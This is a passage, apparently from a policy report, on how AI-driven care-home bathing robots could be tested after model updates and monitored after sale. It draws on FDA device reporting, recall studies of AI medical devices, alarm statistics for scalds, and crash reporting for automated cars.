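Tests without residents are also much easier to repeat. Fifty robots would need a month to complete the 30,000-bath temperature test, and a model that changes monthly would be obsolete by then. 150 robots could finish it in ten days.

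The manufacturer can test a new version of the planner by replaying old requests. The fleet receives about 1.5 million requests a month, and a computer can run all of them through the new version without moving a robot. Staff then examine only the requests that the new version handles differently. If both versions specify 38 degrees for a bath, staff don't need to review that request. Replay is a much weaker test of the control model, because the recording no longer matches once the new model moves the arm differently.

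If these comparisons suggest that two versions are similar, the manufacturer could count the old hours at a discount:

upper bound = 3 / (new hours + w × old hours)

Here w is a weight between 0 (ignore the old hours) and 1 (count them in full). The formula assumes that no serious harm occurred in either period. With 240,000 new hours and 2.64 million from the previous eleven months, a weight of 0.5 gives a bound of 1.9 per million hours, and a weight of 0.1 gives 6.0. Statisticians call this weighting a power prior. In its 2010 guidance on Bayesian trials, the FDA accepts that evidence from an earlier generation of a device can inform the study of a later one.

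The answer depends heavily on the weight w, which nobody can measure directly. A manufacturer under pressure to release an update will be tempted to choose a high value, so it should set the rule for choosing w before it sees the new results. If it retrains only the grasping skill, a weight near 1 is reasonable for tasks that involve no grasping. If it replaces the base model, w should start at 0.

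### When someone else changes the model

The manufacturer may not know about an update if the planner runs on a model developer's servers. The developer can change the planner overnight, and 1,000 robots could interpret a word like "toasty" differently the next morning.

Under IEC 62304, most foundation models would count as software of unknown provenance, because they are generally available and were not developed for a medical device. The manufacturer must specify what it needs the software to do, record the exact version, and have a procedure for evaluating upgrades. For higher-risk software, it must also check the supplier's published list of known faults. Model developers publish test results and general limitations, but rarely list specific faults, such as mistaking tablets for mints. Recording the version is also of little use if the supplier can change the model without changing its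 name.

The usual remedy is version pinning, which lets the customer keep using one fixed version until it chooses to move. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate this now, together with notice of changes. Hall Render would also seek audit rights, help with incidents and a plan for what happens if the service ends. Such a plan matters because developers retire old models, and a robot maker given 60 days' notice has to revalidate with a new model in that time or stop its robots. Running the model on the robot gives the manufacturer more control, since the manufacturer can use a simple checksum to detect any change to the weights.

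For models in the cloud, Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024 that manufacturers repeat a performance test every night to detect unannounced changes. This would catch a large change quickly but could miss an increase in a rare, dangerous error. Suppose an update raises the rate of dangerous temperature requests from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If each test covered 1,000 requests, there would be a 37% chance that the first night's test included no dangerous ones, and the robots would already be running baths with the new model.

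The FDA has suggested a way to address a different problem, the manufacturer's lack of information. Model developers could voluntarily submit a confidential filing called a foundation model master file. Hall Render says it could include the model's architecture, the origins of its training data, known failures, guardrails and commitments about updates. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer to the file in their applications without seeing its contents. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can tell the FDA what is in it without telling the drug company.

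Supporters expect more consistent reviews and less duplication, because ten device makers could refer to one file. Innolitics think developers could use such disclosures to attract customers in health care. The main doubt is whether developers will volunteer the information. The FDA asks what would make a voluntary file useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Another lawyer told MedTech Dive that the agency may end up relying heavily on companies to report their own updates. Vaidya reports that some health care providers want technology companies held responsible for safety, and those providers would probably not be satisfied with a voluntary filing.

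A model also changes much more often than a capsule's recipe. A file written in January doesn't reliably describe a model that its developer changed in March, so the commitments about updates are probably the most valuable part of the file. The robot's manufacturer can't read the file and therefore can't use it to find hazards. A contract that requires the developer to share known failures and announce changes would help the manufacturer more, though a small robot company may lack the bargaining power to get one.

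### Updates that repair hazards

Slowing updates also has drawbacks. CTA, the American consumer technology industry's association, argues that rules designed for physical devices could undermine "rapid safety updates". Industry groups therefore don't all want new rules. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the device makers' association AdvaMed considers the FDA's existing powers sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wants the agency to update its pathways.

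The argument for speed is strongest when the robots are already hurting people. Suppose the operator discovers that the model mishandles repeated requests for "a bit warmer" and scalds one resident a month. If the corrected version needs three months of review and the robots keep running baths in the meantime, three more residents would be scalded. The operator could immediately stop the robots from running baths, but carers would then have to run 4,000 a day. At 15 minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours of work a day, and some residents would go unwashed.

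But a hurried repair can do more damage than the original fault. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update meant to help detect new attacks. The update was faulty and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals. A retrained model sent to every robot at once could make 1,000 robots fail at the same time and in the same way, and some of those failures might be harder to notice than a crashed computer.

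The manufacturer can often make the urgent repair before the risky one. It can lower the temperature limit in the conventional controller on the first day, after a short test, and retrain the model later under the full protocol. Even a tighter limit needs some testing, because a robot barred from a corridor may be unable to stay with a resident who has fallen there. If the retrained model causes problems, the manufacturer can return the robots to the old version, but that version still has the original fault, so the lower temperature limit has to stay in place.

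## Can surveillance after sale catch what testing missed?

A manufacturer can only return its robots to an older version if somebody notices that the new one is hurting people. Medical device regulators have a large system for detecting such harm. It works best when a part breaks and injures someone straight away, and much less well when software makes a bad decision.

### What device makers have to report

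American manufacturers must tell the FDA about any death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again, so the rule covers some near misses. They usually have 30 days, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). The deadline is five working days if the company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals and nursing homes must also report deaths linked to a device.

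European deadlines are shorter. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* lists them as two days for a serious public health threat, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and 15 for other serious incidents. The manufacturer must also have a surveillance plan for each device, with thresholds for reassessing the balance of benefit and risk. If minor incidents become significantly more frequent, it must report the trend. It also writes periodic safety update reports for devices above the lowest risk classes, according to BEUDAMED (2026), a website with tools for preparing such reports.

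A manufacturer that finds a problem may change the design, warn users or recall the product. A software correction can count as a recall even if the device isn't sent back. Companies start most recalls themselves, sometimes after the FDA asks or orders them to.

The American reports go into MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), a public FDA database. BEUDAMED counted about 25 million reports in the agency's public data in mid-2026. Manufacturers submit more than 95% of reports, according to RAPS, so the company whose product may be at fault usually writes the account of what happened.

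### Late, incomplete and hard to count

Many reports arrive too late to give much warning. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study of 4.4 million manufacturer reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Companies sent 71% of them on time and 13.6% late, and the rest had missing or invalid dates. Most of the late reports came more than six months after the company learned of the event. They included 1,004 deaths.

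 That count covers all the late reports, over half of which involved just three manufacturers and 13 devices, including infusion pumps and glucose monitors.

The FDA also lets some companies combine incidents into summary reports, a practice it said it had ended in 2019. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study that found the agency had continued it through unpublished exemptions. In 57% of the summary reports, the manufacturer identified no problem with the device or its use. Companies also wrongly marked 11% of the reports as covering a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

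Even complete reports would not give an accident rate. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × accidents per use × share of accidents reported

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery that had been on sale for about three years when its maker added machine learning in 2021. The FDA had received eight reports about the system by then and has received at least 100 since. At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were inside a patient's head. Two patients who had strokes are suing.

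That is roughly a ninefold increase in reports per year. The new software may have made the device more dangerous, but surgeons may also have used it more often or become more willing to report problems. The reports don't include the number of operations, so nobody can tell these explanations apart using MAUDE alone. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, told Reuters that there is no credible evidence of a causal link between the system or its AI and any alleged injury.

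### Why reports seldom identify the software

Reuters found at least 1,401 reports on AI devices from 2021 to October 2025, at least 115 of which mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports to AI devices, and *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* gives 489. The studies cover different devices and periods, and the reports are also hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the standard device names have no AI-specific codes, so its researchers had to screen reports by hand.

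Once found, the reports often lack facts an investigator would need. In Babic and colleagues' sample, none included the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% did not indicate whether a health professional had made the report, compared with 43% for devices in general. Fewer than five AI devices accounted for over 98% of the events, but this may reflect more diligent reporting by their makers rather than greater danger. The database recorded two deaths, and in both cases the family's account gave no sign that the device was involved.

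People who report device problems can see a snapped drill bit but not an error inside a neural network. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016) covers 14 years of MAUDE reports on surgical robots and an estimated 1.75 million operations. According to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (2026), the 10,624 reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Pieces of burnt or broken instruments falling into the patient made up 14.7% of the reports, and system or software errors made up 5.0%. Those robots copied the surgeon's movements, so their software made few decisions that could be wrong, but the figures also reflect which failures people could see.

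Even when people notice a software fault, their reports of it can end up in different categories. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (Rowe and Rowe, 2026) examined 140 Australian reports on robots and navigation systems for joint replacement. In eleven of them, the software had failed to warn that a planned cut would notch the thigh bone. Those eleven were spread over four categories, including one under mechanical failure, so an analyst who only counted reports in each category could have missed that they described the same fault. Seven of them arrived on a single day, probably because the company sent them together. In another eight reports, a navigation system's display disagreed with the result of the operation, and no error message had appeared.

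American data have a similar problem. In reports the FDA received from May to September 2026, problem codes for software, operating systems and application programs appeared about 27,000 times, while the code for an adverse event with no identified device or use problem appeared about 67,000 times.

Some faults don't show up in any single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. That estimate may have been good. But if the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly calibrated, though no doctor has seen a malfunction to report. Likewise, a carer who sees the robot run one bath at 40 degrees has nothing to report. Someone would have to compare hundreds of baths to discover that the robot runs hotter water for residents who mumble.

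### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls are better evidence than single reports, because the company has accepted that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls, affecting 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

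The early recalls suggest that surveillance catches some faults quickly and that testing before sale should have caught more of them. The study probably undercounted corrections, because it left out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls. A robot maker could similarly fix a dangerous grasp with an overnight software update and leave no public record of any injuries the grasp had caused.

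*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combined MAUDE with safety notices from 18 European countries. It counted 43 recalled devices out of 903, and the median recall came about 15 months after authorisation. Eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources had been recalled, but 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither. Matching by product name may have missed some reports, but manufacturers probably learned of many faults in other ways, such as their own tests or customers' complaints.

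The most common problems among the recalled products were with how people used the device. This should worry the care home, because a resident can use a robot in many more ways than a radiologist can use scan software.

### Less evidence before sale in return for monitoring

The FDA has asked whether closer monitoring after sale could make up for more uncertainty before sale. Innolitics lists three monitoring methods from the agency's discussion paper, and each would find different faults in the care home.

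Repeat benchmarking reruns the device's original tests and compares the scores with the original pass marks. It would reveal that a new model had started to interpret "toasty" as 50 degrees, but not that a plumber had replaced the mixing valves, because the tests don't include the building.

In sampled review, independent clinicians check some of the device's real inputs and outputs. They can recognise problems that no benchmark covers, but a random sample will contain few rare errors. If reviewers checked 1% of the fleet's baths, they would see 14,600 a year, of which only about 1.5 would be dangerously hot. The operator should send them every bath that set off a thermometer alarm, and use the random sample to look for problems that no sensor detects.

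Drift detection monitors changes in the inputs or in the device's performance. It could reveal that requests for warmer water had doubled since October, or that more residents with poor feeling in their skin had moved in. This can give a warning before anybody is hurt. But drift detection doesn't show whether a change is dangerous, so someone has to investigate each alert.

Innolitics strongly supports trading some testing before sale for monitoring afterward, and proposed something similar to the FDA in 2024. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one population, while monitoring can find failures nobody predicted and lets a company spend less before it has revenue. The consultancy sells this kind of work to manufacturers, but it is right about what a study before sale can miss, and the problem is greater for robots whose models change every few weeks.

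Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice. Its reluctance is understandable, because a regulator has the most leverage before it lets a product onto the market. After that, a company may be slow to finish the studies it promised, as some drug makers were.

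Surveillance also requires staff to read the results. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key unit were laid off or left in early 2025. The health department replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to other products and is still recruiting.

Lee and colleagues suggest keeping some leverage through a clearance that expires unless the manufacturer produces confirming data. For the care home, permission to run baths could lapse after six months unless independent thermometers showed that the robots were meeting their target. This would work for faults that make the water too hot before anyone is burned, but less well for falls, which may give no such warning.

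### How many scalds would raise the alarm?

Suppose the estimate of 1.46 scalds a year is correct, and the operator wants to know if the rate doubles. If scalds occur independently, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly k scalds when the expected number is λ is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

The operator sets an alarm at five scalds. With λ = 1.46, the chance of five or more is 1.7%, so false alarms are rare. If the rate doubles to 2.92, the chance rises to only 17%, so the alarm would fail to go off about five times in six, even if staff reported every scald.

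The table compares this alarm with others the operator could set. Each has less than a 2% chance of a false alarm per year.

| What the operator counts | Expected number | Alarm at | Chance of catching a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalds among 1,000 robots in a year | 1.46 | 5 | 17% |
| The same, if staff report half of them | 0.73 | 4 | 6% |
| Scalds among 10,000 robots in a year | 14.6 | 24 | 86% |
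| The same, if staff report half of them | 7.3 | 14 | 60% |
| Dangerously hot baths among 1,000 robots in 30 days | 12 | 24 | 53% in the first month, 89% within three |

Pooling the records of 10,000 robots that share a model helps a lot, but even then the alarm would not go off until at least 24 people had been scalded. It also requires competing manufacturers to share their records, probably through the model's developer, and to run the same version of the model. An average across many buildings can hide a single home with no mixing valves.

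Near misses are much better for this purpose. At the assumed rate of 1 in 10,000, the fleet's 4,000 baths a day include about 12 dangerously hot ones every 30 days. If that number doubles, the operator has a better than even chance of noticing within a month. At the doubled rate, the fleet would scald a resident only about once every four months, so the operator could easily notice the increase before the first injury.

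This works only if the readings come from a thermometer that doesn't depend on the robot. The operator must also keep counting scalds, because the log of hot baths measures only P1. If carers stop checking the water because the robot is usually right, P2 rises and more residents are scalded, but the number of hot baths stays the same.

### What the robot could record

A robot can record far more than a pump can, including camera images, requests, planned actions, joint positions, forces and the software version. An investigator could use these records to reconstruct an accident, which few MAUDE reports allow. But storing everything is expensive. Three cameras recording at 5 megabits a second each would produce 54 gigabytes per robot in an eight-hour day, or 54 terabytes for the fleet.

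A practical design would overwrite most video within hours and save the minute before and after a trigger, such as a hard contact or a hot bath. The robot should also save a few random clips, because triggers only cover hazards that somebody has already thought of.

From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require manufacturers to enable logging of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload. Where machine learning performs a safety function, the machine must also record data about its safety decisions and keep that data for a year. These logs are for showing an authority that the machine complies, so the regulation doesn't require anyone to search them for trends.

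A camera that helps explain an accident in the bath also records the resident naked. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that images from test versions of iRobot's vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on a toilet, had reached online groups used by the workers who labelled them. iRobot said its testers had agreed to share data. A resident with dementia may be unable to agree, and visitors may not know that the robot is recording.

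Water temperature, tap position, arm force and software version would explain most scalds without video. The operator could record these for every bath and store encrypted bathroom video only on the robot, unopened unless there is an accident. Monitoring is harder in private homes, because there may be no carer or independent thermometer to check the robot's records, and a family may reasonably refuse to send any recordings to the manufacturer.

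### Who would have to report a scald?

If the robot were a medical device, its manufacturer would have to report a serious scald to the FDA, as well as a malfunction that produced dangerously hot water but hurt nobody. These duties probably don't apply if the company has made no medical claim.

Other American rules cover only parts of the gap. Employers must report deaths and certain severe injuries among employees to the workplace safety agency, but this rule does not cover care home residents. Companies that sell consumer products must report defects that could create a substantial hazard, usually within 24 hours, but a manufacturer that sells only to care home operators could argue that its robot is not a consumer product. The home may have to report the injury to its own regulator, which might record that a resident was burnt in the bath without learning which model set the water temperature.

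There appears to be no official public register of robot accidents comparable to MAUDE. A 2023 study had to search records of American workplace deaths by keyword, and found 41 between 1992 and 2017 that involved robots. Most of those robots were fixed industrial machines.

Accidents with humanoids tend to become public by chance. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at the humanoid company Figure AI, sued the company. He alleged that it had fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had gashed a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had fired him for poor performance. The public learned of the alleged refrigerator incident only through this employment dispute. If it happened as he described, a medical device maker would probably have had to report it as a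 malfunction, because the next blow could have hit a person.

### What automated cars have shown

Automated cars are a closer comparison than pumps, because they move among people and many of them run the same software. In June 2021 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was active within 30 seconds of impact. Companies must report these crashes even if the system was not at fault. They originally had one day to report serious crashes, which the agency extended to five days in 2025.

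In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle. A few minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same truck. The software in both cars had wrongly predicted how the truck would move. Waymo updated the fleet and filed a recall covering 444 vehicles. It was able to find the fault from two minor crashes because it had detailed logs and knew which software each car was running.

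Regulators still depend on the company to report honestly what its logs show. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, although the car's video had recorded the whole event. It later recalled 950 cars and paid a $1.5 million penalty.

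A crash report also can't reveal a danger that hasn't yet caused a crash. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, some of them after an update meant to fix the problem. The evidence came from cameras on the buses, which did the job an independent thermometer would do in the care home. No child was hurt, so the crash order did not require a report, but Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that December.

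NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars have driven, so its crash counts, like MAUDE's event counts, can't be converted into rates. An order for robots could avoid this by requiring companies to report hours worked and baths run. The care home operator could write the same terms into its purchase contract without waiting for a regulator. The manufacturer would report every dangerously hot bath and hard contact within a day, with the software version, and would pass on similar events from its other customers. The operator would need the right to check those reports against its own thermometer readings, and to stop the robots from running baths if the two disagreed.
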